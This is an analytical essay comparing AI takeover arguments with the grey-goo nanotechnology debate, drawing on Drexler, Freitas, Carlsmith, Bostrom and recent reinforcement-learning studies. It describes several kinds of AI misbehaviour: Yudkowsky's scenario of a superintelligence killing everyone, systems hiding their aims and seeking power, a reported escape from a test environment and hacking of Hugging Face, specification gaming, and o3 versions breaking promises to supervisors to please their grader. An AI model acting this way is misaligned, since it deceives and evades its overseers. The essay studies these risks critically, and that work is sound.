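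Misuse can begin at a much lower level of AI capability, because an attacker may already be able to do most of the work and need help with only one difficult step. Models such as GPT-6 Astra are already capable enough for attacks on computers. But the less capable the AI, the more the attacker has to contribute, and the harder it is to believe that an attack would cause extinction, however terrible it was.

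If AI progress stopped tomorrow, the superintelligence Nielsen warns about would never arrive, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be reduced to a concern about workers having less bargaining power. Some misuse would remain. So, unlike evidence for mechanosynthesis, evidence for AI capability arrives gradually, and some already exists, which strengthens the case for AI risk. But most of the different AI dangers depend on the same trend continuing, so their number adds less support than it would if they were independent.

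### What a chemist could attack

Chemists cannot refute the argument that AI will escape human control, but this may be only because the argument specifies no physical mechanism for them to dispute. If so, the lack of a refutation from chemists is not evidence that the argument is strong.

*Nanosystems*, by contrast, made claims specific enough to be proved wrong. As Rintamaki shows, Drexler opened the book with a list of figures. He proposed to position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres and to run machinery at about a billion cycles a second, with logic gates that give off less than 10⁻²¹ joules of heat each time they switch. Anyone with the right training can check such numbers. At room temperature, for example, a gate that erases one bit of information must give off at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. Drexler's gates would therefore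 have to work without erasing information, and a critic can examine whether the design achieves that.

"Intelligence" has no such unit, and a time horizon in hours is only a partial substitute. "Takeover" is even vaguer. If a critic shows that one method of takeover would fail, a defender can propose another or suggest that a superintelligence would find one. Drexler had a little of this freedom because he could always choose a different reaction, but he eventually had to specify a molecule.

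*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the answer because they founded an AI company whose work, according to its critics, will destroy the world. They object that the book relies on parables and never clearly sets out its premises. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. They want a theory that also makes predictions about earlier and weaker systems, so that observations could count against it. They do not ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists, which would be unreasonable. Without such predictions, they say, any amount of friendliness from an AI is compatible with hidden motives, just as a colleague who brings cookies to the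 office could be suspected of planning to poison everyone.

A less specific claim is often more likely to be true. A burglar is more likely to enter a house somehow than to enter by the kitchen window, and the owner can sensibly buy insurance without knowing how a burglar would get in. But the owner can consult burglary statistics. No such statistics exist for superintelligent machines, so even a general claim about their risk needs some other support.

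According to *Book review*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the outcome of superintelligence to an ice cube in hot water, which will certainly melt although nobody can predict the path of each molecule. The example shows that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. But the prediction about ice is supported by a well-tested theory of heat and by everyone's experience of watching ice melt. A prediction about superintelligence has no such theory or experience to support it, so the comparison illustrates the kind of knowledge Yudkowsky and Soares claim but doesn't show that they have it.

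Defenders also point out that if optimists and pessimists expect AI to behave identically until the dangerous moment, nothing observed before then can refute either side. This is fair, and it is a reason for both sides to be less confident.

Some versions of the AI argument are specific enough for critics to dispute. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his end date partly so that many of his readers would live to see his claims confirmed or refuted. He defines the systems he means and sets a threshold of a trillion dollars in damage for one stage of the process. A critic can dispute the third premise's claim that alignment is difficult or the fifth's assumption that no effective response comes, and evidence about today's systems bears on both. The complaint about vagueness is therefore strong against anyone who is nearly certain of doom, but much weaker against Carlsmith, whose overall probability estimate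 was 5%.

### Scenarios that depend on nanotechnology

One well-known AI scenario relies on molecular manufacturing, which makes it specific enough for a chemist to dispute. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky described what he called a lower bound on how a superintelligence could kill everyone. The superintelligence would order custom-made proteins over the internet and persuade somebody to mix them. The proteins would form a small factory, which would build "diamondoid bacteria", machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. These would spread around the world, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike at a set time.

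This scenario depends on getting from proteins to rigid machines, the step in Drexler's route that Richard Jones doubted. It also requires the premises about AI and those about general mechanosynthesis to be true, so it cannot be more likely than either set of premises.

In 2023, a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale examined the "diamondoid bacteria" scenario. The physicist found that the phrase appeared nowhere in the scientific literature and that Yudkowsky seemed to have coined it about two years earlier. The closest real research was the attempt by Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators to build with diamond. In one of their simulations, a germanium-tipped tool failed to leave its pair of carbon atoms on the surface four times out of five. Two such tools would also fuse if their tips touched. The physicist guessed that molecular factories were at least 60 years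 away at the current rate of research.

Superintelligence might shorten that time, but the physicist expected the need for experiments to limit how much. An AI that relied on human laboratories would have to work at human speed. To work faster, it would need an automated laboratory, which somebody would first have to build, probably over several years, and people would have a good chance of noticing. The Ottawa team has since placed carbon pairs on silicon with a success rate of over 90%, which makes the simulation weaker evidence than it was but doesn't affect the point about experiments.

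In the discussion that followed, one defender said the right question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The defender guessed that they had about a 50% chance of producing some powerful kind of molecular factory, but only a 5% chance of producing one made of diamond-like material. The defender admitted making these numbers up and suspected the physicist of doing the same. Yudkowsky said he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria. The physicist thought this was worse, because all living bacteria are full of covalent bonds, the ordinary strong bonds between atoms, so the new phrase did not distinguish the machines from natural life.

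The most common defence of citing nanotechnology in warnings about AI is that it is only one example. In *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"), a forum post from about 2013, a materials scientist asked why people who worried about AI kept mentioning nanotechnology. One reader answered that a superintelligence would have a dozen powerful technologies to choose from, so at least one would probably work. If each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 72%. But if each also required years of laboratory work that people could interrupt, they would all depend on nobody interrupting it, and having a dozen would help much less.

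The materials scientist had already made a stronger version of the defence, arguing that an AI cleverer than people could take power by ordinary means, such as manipulating voters, making allies and killing enemies. Adding tiny machines could only make the story less probable, although it might make it more vivid.

Nanotechnology would still solve two problems for the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario. An AI that killed everyone would need to keep its power stations and computers running without people, and one that attacked slowly would give people time to respond. Self-copying machines would run the infrastructure and strike everywhere at once. Without them an AI might still take over, but it would probably depend on human helpers for longer and pass through stages at which people could act. Barnett and colleagues expect such stages anyway, because they think AI systems will pass through a period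 of middling power, like that of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. So if the machines are impossible, there is less reason to expect a sudden attack that people could not counter. Carlsmith's argument is unaffected because it never assumed such an attack.

The example has also made some readers trust the argument less. The materials scientist, though sympathetic, felt nervous about showing such writing to colleagues, and would have dismissed the whole subject if the step from clever computers to tiny robots had come first. The critic Émile Torres called diamondoid bacteria "patently ridiculous". Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the danger seriously, has mentioned them among the things that made AI risk feel unreal to him. These reactions don't show how many people turned away for this reason, but only one of them came from an opponent.

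Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies less on a named technology, at least in the passage explaining why people would have only one chance to get AI right. In that passage, an AI might escape onto the internet, improve itself and "invent new kinds of biotechnology (or whatever else it would do)". Biotechnology is a safer example than diamondoid machinery because living cells already show that molecular machines can work in water. The words in brackets shift the argument from any particular invention to the broader claim that a superintelligence would find some means. This avoids Smalley's objection but strengthens the complaint that there is nothing to test.

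The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) says Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He actually gave that date for the technology's arrival, although he did expect extinction to follow. The review adds that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

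## How grey goo would work and why designers could avoid it

A grey goo machine takes in material and energy and builds a copy of itself, and then both machines do the same. Once the first machine is loose, this process requires neither malice nor intelligence.

A passage from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describes how a machine could copy itself. An arm adds a few atoms at a time, following instructions on a molecular tape like the punched paper tape of early computers. The tape holds the plans for every part of the machine, including the tape itself. Drexler estimated that the machine would contain under 150 million atoms, most of them in a simple computer, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. At a million atoms a second, the machine would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium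 takes in good conditions.

If nothing slows the copying, the number of machines after time t is

N = 2^(t/T)

where T is the time one machine takes to build a copy. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings, and 2³⁶ is about 69 billion. If only the original machine did any building, it would have made just 36 copies by then. Drexler added that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. If they were mostly carbon, the same formula would have them outweigh the Earth after about 38 hours.

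Self-replicating machines could not multiply forever. In Drexler's example, they float in a bottle of chemicals and would stop copying themselves when the chemicals ran out. Machines loose in the environment would have far more material, so their limits are harder to work out.

### What stops the doubling

Robert Freitas tried to calculate those limits soon after Joy's article appeared, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He preferred the term "ecophagy", or eating the environment, as a more precise name for grey goo. He estimated that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. At that rate, turning all the carbon in living things into such machines would take about 109 doublings, or three hours. Freitas's own figure is nearer two hours, because in his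 formula each finished part starts working before the rest of the copy is complete.

He estimated that machines drifting on the wind at about 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the globe from a single starting point, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced points. Distance would therefore slow a laboratory accident much more than a planned attack.

Scarce elements would also slow the copying. The machine parts designed by then were 4–8% sulphur by weight, but the human body is only about 0.2% sulphur. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, although a designer might find parts that need less. Energy would be less of a problem while the machines had living things to consume. Ordinary rock contains too little energy to run them, which is why Freitas worried about the biosphere rather than the Earth's crust.

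The tightest limit is waste heat. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 million joules. Keeping the Earth's surface below a given temperature limits how much heat the machines can release each second, and so how many kilograms they can build each second. Once they reach that limit, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With a ceiling of 27°C, machines that could copy themselves in 100 seconds would reach the limit after converting only 0.001% of living matter. The last 17 doublings would then take about seven months, instead of less than half an hour.

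| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 47°C | 7 weeks |
| 100°C, when water boils | 12 days |

The calculation leaves out greenhouse gases, so it starts from an Earth at about 8°C. The first row therefore represents a warming of 4°C, which Freitas thought people would notice in time to respond. Slower machines would produce less heat, but if they consumed living matter below some rate between 0.4% and 10% a year, plants might grow back as fast as the machines destroyed them.

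These results depend on the estimate of 100 million joules. Drexler thought that a nearly perfect process might release a thousandth as much heat, so the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. Basic physics ensures that waste heat imposes some limit, but how strict that limit is depends on engineering that nobody has done.

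Another of Freitas's scenarios, "grey dust", leaves much less time to respond. Airborne machines would run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from the gases in the air. They could block out the sun in two days. Instruments of the time could detect a 1% dimming, but darkness would follow only three and a half hours later. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors would give an earlier warning. He proposed clearing the air with a planet-wide net of microscopic fibres, carried by defensive machines that could not copy themselves. An 88-kilogram load from each of a million launch sites would be enough, and one sweep would take about a day.

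Somebody would have to build these defenses before the dust appeared, using technology as advanced as the attacker's. Joy replied that such a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. Freitas's claim that every scenario he examined allows early detection is therefore more reassuring for slow scenarios than for fast ones.

### What a free-living replicator would need

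The billion-atom machine in Drexler's bottle depends on chemicals that somebody has supplied, so it is not yet grey goo. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, listed five abilities that a replicator would need to live in the wild. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the list and describes factory systems that lack most of those abilities.

| Ability | Free-living replicator | Small fabricator in a factory |
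|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Travels to new material | Stays where it is |
| Shell | Carries a barrier against stray chemicals and ultraviolet light | Relies on the factory's casing |
| Control | Carries complete plans and a computer to read them | Receives signals from an outside computer |
| Metabolism | Breaks down whatever it finds into usable chemicals | Receives chemicals ready to use |
| Fabrication | Builds every part of itself | Builds whatever parts the operator orders |

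The fabricator has only the last ability, and it would do nothing outside the factory. Engineers would have to add the other four on purpose and fit them all into one tiny package. Freitas likewise thought a replicator able to consume the biosphere was very unlikely to arise purely by accident.

Metabolism may be the hardest capability to add. *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* points out that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because each depends on other organisms for food. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly. Szabo, a computer scientist, suspects that any replicator has to trade generality for speed. If so, a machine that could digest every kind of living thing would take much longer than 100 seconds to copy itself. Freitas thought the greatest near-term danger might come from a machine that consumes a single, uniform material, such as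 tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Such a machine could ruin the world's roads without consuming its forests.

None of the five abilities involves understanding. A replicator with all of them would have only the information about its surroundings that its sensors and program provided. It would not recognise that people were trying to destroy it, and if they found a method that worked, it would carry on as before. Its behaviour could improve only if a designer had prepared for that situation or the machines evolved.

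Anything that copies itself with occasional errors can evolve, as bacteria do when they become resistant to antibiotics. But engineers can make a machine check each copy of its instructions and shut down if a single character has changed, so that almost no mutant survives to reproduce. A designer might leave out this check through carelessness or malice.

### Manufacturing without replicators

Phoenix and Drexler argued in "Safe exponential manufacturing", a 2004 paper in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*, that factories could multiply their own output without any free-living machines. They wrote that such systems "need have no ability to move about, use natural resources", or mutate. Drexler summed up the argument by saying that factories without self-copying machines would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a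 runaway replicator requires. He wished he had described molecular manufacturing from the start as a bulky desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, described a factory made of many small fabricators and argued that it should be able to duplicate itself. Growth could therefore still be exponential. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler estimated that a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds, the same time he had given for the machine in the bottle. But each doubling now requires more electricity, cooling and raw material, which people can stop supplying.

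Drexler had concluded that manufacturing did not need runaway replicators, but he still thought physical law allowed them. The Royal Society's 2004 report therefore overstated his concession when it said he had retracted his position on grey goo. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* objects that a safe version of a technology does not stop anyone from building a dangerous one. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw almost no military or commercial value in grey goo, but thought it might appeal to a blackmailer or to the kind of irresponsible hobbyist who releases computer viruses. Phoenix thinks it likely that someone will eventually try to make it, according to Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. The argument in the 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* therefore makes an accident much less plausible, but it offers less protection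 against sabotage. The paper called for a ban on building anything that resembled a dangerous replicator.

Both men considered other dangers, such as mass-produced weapons, more likely and more urgent. GiveWell mentions new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Terrorists might make them in a small workshop, or one country might attack another to keep it from getting the technology first. Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* puts a fast arms race leading to global war first on its list of dangers, which also includes oppressive government.

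All of these depend on what people want and what they fear from one another. Drexler suggested selling factories that could make only a narrow range of products, and he recommended that countries develop the technology together and in the open. He thought governments could probably control access to the factories much as they do with nuclear weapons. But he knew of no effective policy for stopping a country from developing its own, and a better factory design would not solve that problem.

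### Whether the danger requires AI

Some people who worry about AI argue that replicators could wipe out humanity only if they were intelligent. Simple machines would run short of some element, or people would find and destroy them. To survive, replicators would have to seek out new supplies, redesign themselves to use different materials and anticipate attacks. On this view, grey goo is an AI problem, and methods for keeping AI under control would also work against grey goo.

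Simple replicators are more dangerous than the argument implies. Viruses kill millions of people without any intelligence, and an airborne replicator that only removed carbon dioxide could freeze the planet. A designer can also plan the machines' behavior in advance. Freitas describes an attack in which machines spread quietly, multiply to a set number and then all switch from copying themselves to destroying. To catch such machines early, he considers inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, which would take roughly 10²¹ monitoring machines.

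Intelligence matters more the longer an attack lasts. If grey dust could darken the sky within hours of discovery, a fixed program might be enough, because nobody would have time to find its weaknesses. But if waste heat slowed an attack so that it took months, people could study the machines and change their defences while the machines kept following the same program. An AI system that noticed the new defences and adapted to them would then make a great difference.

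Software copies itself more easily than any assembler would. Copying an AI model only requires copying its files, although running the copy takes chips and electricity, which limit its spread much as sulphur and heat would limit a replicator's. But copying alone doesn't make software dangerous, since companies put the same harmless programs on billions of phones. Even a computer worm, which spreads without anyone's help and can do great damage, exploits only the flaws its author chose, so repairing those flaws stops it.

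Most warnings about AI concern systems that would look for another flaw in their safeguards after people fixed one. Such a system might copy itself to achieve a goal, and if people prevented that, it could try something else. AI developers also face a harder choice than Phoenix and Drexler did, because a factory's customers lose nothing if its parts cannot function in the wild, while many of AI's customers are paying for software that can find its own way around obstacles.

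## Goal-directed AI systems: the argument, the evidence and the dispute

A goal-directed system selects actions because they bring about some outcome and changes course when blocked, which a replicator with a fixed program can't do.

Suppose a computer network has ten weak points, and its defenders have a 95% chance of securing each one. A worm written to exploit just one of them has a 5% chance of getting in. If these chances are independent, an attacker that tries all ten has about a 40% chance, because the defenders secure every point only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Even if the defenders had a 99% chance of securing each point, the attacker's chance would be about 10%. However, each failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice the attacker.

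So a warning about goal-directed AI depends on people building systems that pursue goals and on those goals being dangerous, but not on any one method of attack.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals (goals pursued for their own sake) would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that AI systems would tend to do this, and Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

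*Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), gives the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems. Such a system could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs. A system meant to cure a disease could use money too, and either system would fail if someone switched it off too soon. Neither has to value money or survival for its own sake to benefit from them.

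This claim is about what would be useful, so it predicts behaviour only if the system acts on a final goal. A chatbot asked how a company might corner the copper market will list the steps, including borrowing a great deal of money. If the next question is on an unrelated subject, it will answer that. The chatbot has reasoned about instrumental goals without acting on any of them.

The goal must also be one that more resources would help achieve. Bales and colleagues mention the goal of doing nothing as an exception. A more realistic exception might be the goal of summarising a particular file by five o'clock, since more money would be little help.

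The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined several of the supposed subgoals and found the case for some much better than for others. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because, like its own developers, it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, objects that future systems will not have goals drawn at random from everything imaginable, since their training and their developers' intentions will limit the possibilities. Power may not serve the goals that AI systems actually have, even if it serves most conceivable goals. Bales and colleagues agree that the argument would be better if its defenders said more about which goals are likely. They add that Gallow's negative results have the same weakness, because he assumes that an AI's desires are a random sample.

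### From useful means to catastrophe

Instrumental convergence is only the first part of what Bales and colleagues call the problem of power-seeking, because a system that sought power would also have to get it. It might be far better than people at persuasion, weapons design or trading shares. Software is easy to copy, so a large number of less capable systems might gain power by cooperating. People might also hand over power voluntarily, as an army might by letting AI control its drones, and none of these possibilities requires the systems to be conscious.

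Powerful AI systems would be catastrophic if they competed with people for resources, or disempowered people to keep them from interfering. Developers might deploy such systems because they didn't believe in the danger, because competition left them too little time for safety, or because, as Carlsmith feared, the systems hid their aims.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine is unlikely to come to share human values by itself. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept this for intelligence in the narrow sense of skill at choosing means to a goal. But they argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would need a broader intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on its goals, and that it would then be unlikely to keep an arbitrary one. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history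 have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

Developers can try to choose harmless goals, but reinforcement learning does not let them write a goal directly into a system. They reward results, and sometimes they reward the wrong ones. One program was meant to win a boat race, but its developers rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them. Even a sensible reward can produce a goal that suits only the training environment. Another program learned to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and to pick up shields for protection. It kept collecting shields in places without monsters, where this wasted its effort.

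Bales and colleagues think the premise that advanced AI systems will have goals at all may deserve more scrutiny. One argument for this premise starts from the cost of having inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original fruit and less money. According to the argument, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way must behave as though it were maximising some quantity, and so it has a goal. Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley have separately argued that avoiding exploitation does not lead so directly to maximising. A more basic difficulty is that any sequence of actions maximises something, if only the quantity "doing exactly what this system did", so the conclusion predicts very little unless someone says what the system is maximising.

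Carlsmith's case for the premise is more practical. He argues that systems that pursue goals competently are useful for complicated work, so developers may build them on purpose, or training may produce them unintentionally. Bales and colleagues regard the question as open, along with the disputes over convergence and orthogonality.

### Drexler's case for leaving goals out

Drexler, who wrote the grey goo warning, disputes this premise. He had already argued that factories could work without free-living replicators. Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026) similarly argues that people can have AI's abilities without building autonomous agents that pursue their own aims.

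He first argues that because every intelligent being people have met is a product of evolution, they picture a powerful AI as a creature with its own aims that resists control. But evolution selects whole organisms. An animal that fails to survive and reproduce passes nothing on, so each of its abilities either helped its ancestors to reproduce or came along with something that did. AI developers select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, designs that learn efficiently and data that lead to the behaviour they want, and none of these choices depends on whether a system tries to preserve itself.

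Several things an animal needs are therefore optional for an AI. Engineers can copy a model, so it doesn't have to reproduce. They can update it from outside, start it when they need it and leave it idle otherwise. Many copies can share what each has learned, so no individual copy has to protect itself for that knowledge to persist.

Drexler thinks the result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when somebody gives it one. Large projects can work the same way. Some AI systems would draft alternative plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose among them. Other systems would then carry out particular tasks with limited authority and resources, and still others would monitor the results. Organisations already run large projects this way. This approach limits what each system may do and doesn't need to limit how intelligent it is.

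Drexler concedes that instrumental convergence holds for systems that act on final goals. His only complaint is that many writers leave out that condition. He also accepts that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways, and that some kinds of training or deployment could make this worse. Language models learn from text written by people who want to stay alive and gain power, and can reproduce the behavior that follows from those desires when the context prompts it. Drexler thinks such patterns are easier to change than an animal's drives, because the rest of the system isn't organized around them.

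Drexler doesn't conclude that AI is safe. Developers keep the systems that people like, much as breeders kept the dogs that people liked, and he fears that this will produce AI that is too good at pleasing people. Social media algorithms are an existing example. They maximise engagement, as their designers intended, and he blames them for addiction and polarisation. More capable systems could do what people selected them to do, giving people what they seem to want, and still weaken their judgement and their ability to act for themselves.

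The essay is least convincing on the burden of proof. Drexler writes that his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, whereas he has to show only that some capable designs do not. That is a good answer to anyone who calls disaster inevitable, but the existence of a safe design doesn't refute the warning that somebody will probably build a dangerous one. A safe nanofactory would not have stopped a saboteur from building replicators either. The risk therefore depends largely on whether AI companies and their customers will prefer the safe design.

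The philosopher Maarten Boudry reached similar conclusions in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) before coming across Drexler's essay. He thinks the debate suffers from using the word "goal" for two different things. An animal's goals are lasting drives that are tied to its own survival and that it brings to every situation, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context. "Deception" has a similar double meaning. A moth whose wings mimic something else does not intend to deceive, but its genes spread if the mimicry works. Nothing about a deployed language model's future depends on whether it fools anyone, so Boudry sees only the appearance of deception, though he agrees that the appearance can be worrying enough.

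Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich regard present AI as fully domesticated. Their critics replied that people will soon not understand how AI works inside and will be able to judge it only by its outward behaviour. Boudry answers that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But he worries about software that copies itself outside human control, because natural selection could eventually give it real drives. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

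Boudry writes that a language model will "just sit there impassively until the end of time" if nobody asks it anything. That is true of a chatbot, but it is less reassuring about an agent that works for many hours on one instruction. One of his readers pointed out that agents now pursue goals over short periods, and expected these to become much longer. Another mentioned an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

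### Whether long tasks require something like wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict an AI's behaviour by reasoning as though it had desires like a person's. Their argument does not require the AI to actually have them. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about their book, objects that a computer follows instructions and so cannot want anything. It describes goal-like behaviour as a property of a system's training that is no evidence of independent agency.

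In this thin sense, a system wants something if it keeps finding its way back to the same target whatever obstacles it meets. Some people who worry about AI argue that being good at long tasks requires this. A biologist can't plan a response to every possible result of every experiment, because there are too many, so someone has to look at each result and decide what to do next. An AI that takes over that work has to keep steering towards the aim. On this view, early language models seemed to want nothing for the same reason that they were bad at long projects.

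Critics reply that a system can be very good at reaching a goal within a task and still be harmless outside it. A chess program adapts to everything its opponent plays, but it will do nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board. Similarly, a person could ask a model at every stage of a project which step would help most, and then take that step. The model would adapt its advice to every setback, but if the person switched to a different project the next day, it would help with that instead. In most warnings, the danger comes from aims that people cannot change by giving a new instruction.

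Defenders of the argument answer that a system can pursue a goal even if the model inside it does not. A programmer can write software that prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and repeats the process. Auto-GPT, an early assistant built around OpenAI's models, was an attempt at this. Leaving goals out of the model is therefore not enough to keep them out of the system, although the surrounding software still provides a place to set limits and an obvious way to stop it.

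Customers also have a reason to want agents that need little supervision. An agent that can do a week's work is worth less if it has to stop for approval every hour. After two days with Claude Fable 5, Willison (2026) called it "relentlessly proactive" and reported that it would use almost any trick available to reach its goal. This is one user's impression, but the product is on sale. Drexler's arrangement, in which people choose among plans, would suit decisions about a power station better than it would suit a programmer who wants a bug fixed overnight.

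### Which motivations training rewards

Drexler is right that developers do not select AI systems for survival, but they do select for reward, and several different motivations can earn it. The behavioural selection model is a way to work out which motivations would do well, based on the principle that training strengthens whatever patterns inside a system lead to rewarded behaviour. "Motivation" here means only a tendency to choose actions that the system expects to lead to a certain result.

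| Motivation | Why it does well in training | Likely behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | High reward is what it aims for | Follows whatever seems to be judging it |
| Scheming for a long-term goal | Good scores preserve its influence until it can pursue the goal | Seeks power, which serves most long-term goals |
| A mixture of narrow habits | Each habit earns reward in its own kind of task | Much as in training, with possible surprises in new situations |
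| Doing what developers intend | It earns reward wherever the reward matches the intention | What the developers wanted |

All four motivations can look the same during training. If the reward is flawed, the intended motivation has a disadvantage, because a system that exploits the flaws scores higher. But training does not always find the highest-scoring behaviour, because a system starts with habits from the text it was trained on, and training cannot reward a trick the system never tries. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on reward-seeking and related motivations, calls it "far from certain" that such motivations will arise. The model therefore lists possible motivations without establishing which will arise.

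Researchers have begun to measure the process. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a formula from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. It applies to a common method of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. After each batch of attempts, a behaviour gains strength according to

gain = k × π × A

where π is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, A is how much better than average those attempts score, and k is a constant for the training method. Suppose one behaviour appears in 1% of attempts and has an advantage of 2, while another appears in 20% and has an advantage of 0.5. The first product is 0.02 and the second is 0.1, so the commoner behaviour initially gains five times as fast although it helps less. A behaviour with π equal to zero gains nothing. The formula also worked for removing misbehaviour by changing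 the reward, which supports Drexler's view that developers can reshape what a system has learned.

But a trait can spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple simulated learner, whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. The researchers added a trait that tended to accompany high quality, and it became more common during training. When they made it accompany poor quality instead, it became rarer. Self-preservation could in principle spread in the same way if it accompanied good performance, though the simulation doesn't show that this happens.

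In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research provide a more general framework. They quantified the pressures that make a trait more or less common in training, and tested the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work on every task. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because working out what the grader rewards helps with both chess problems and writing code, whereas a habit that helps with chess problems is useless for code.

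An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, illustrates how this could happen. In the model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

If this is right, the pressure to build general-purpose systems also favours general-purpose motivations. But van der Weij and colleagues' framework describes how common a trait becomes, and a trait can be as trivial as a writing style. The framework can help researchers find out why a dangerous goal spread, but it is not evidence that any system has one. We also can't infer from a trait's success in training how the system will behave elsewhere. Researchers still lack a principled account of what agents trained in sequence will do in new environments, so in *Understanding Goal Generalisation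 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Models that side with their grader

A model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically as long as helping users earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

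Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The researchers used training because a capable model might treat the same claims as false, or as signs of a test, if they appeared in its instructions. They then ran each copy about 300 times on a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

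| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had read that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it had read that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The results would have gone the other way if the late version had cared mainly about what OpenAI's leaders wanted. In many cases its written reasoning made the choice explicit. Even before reading any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as the copy in the first column.

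The same tendency appeared in choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more often with the grader against users or developers, although the trend was stronger on some tests than others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities and left out the grader, training changed the results comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more suggestible. Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

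This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about its grader, at least in the behavioural sense, but much weaker evidence of a lasting goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to certain kinds of situation, so a model might think about graders during coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Their method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from a schemer, which seeks it to protect some other goal.

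The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's, or the result may apply to fewer models than the original researchers expect.

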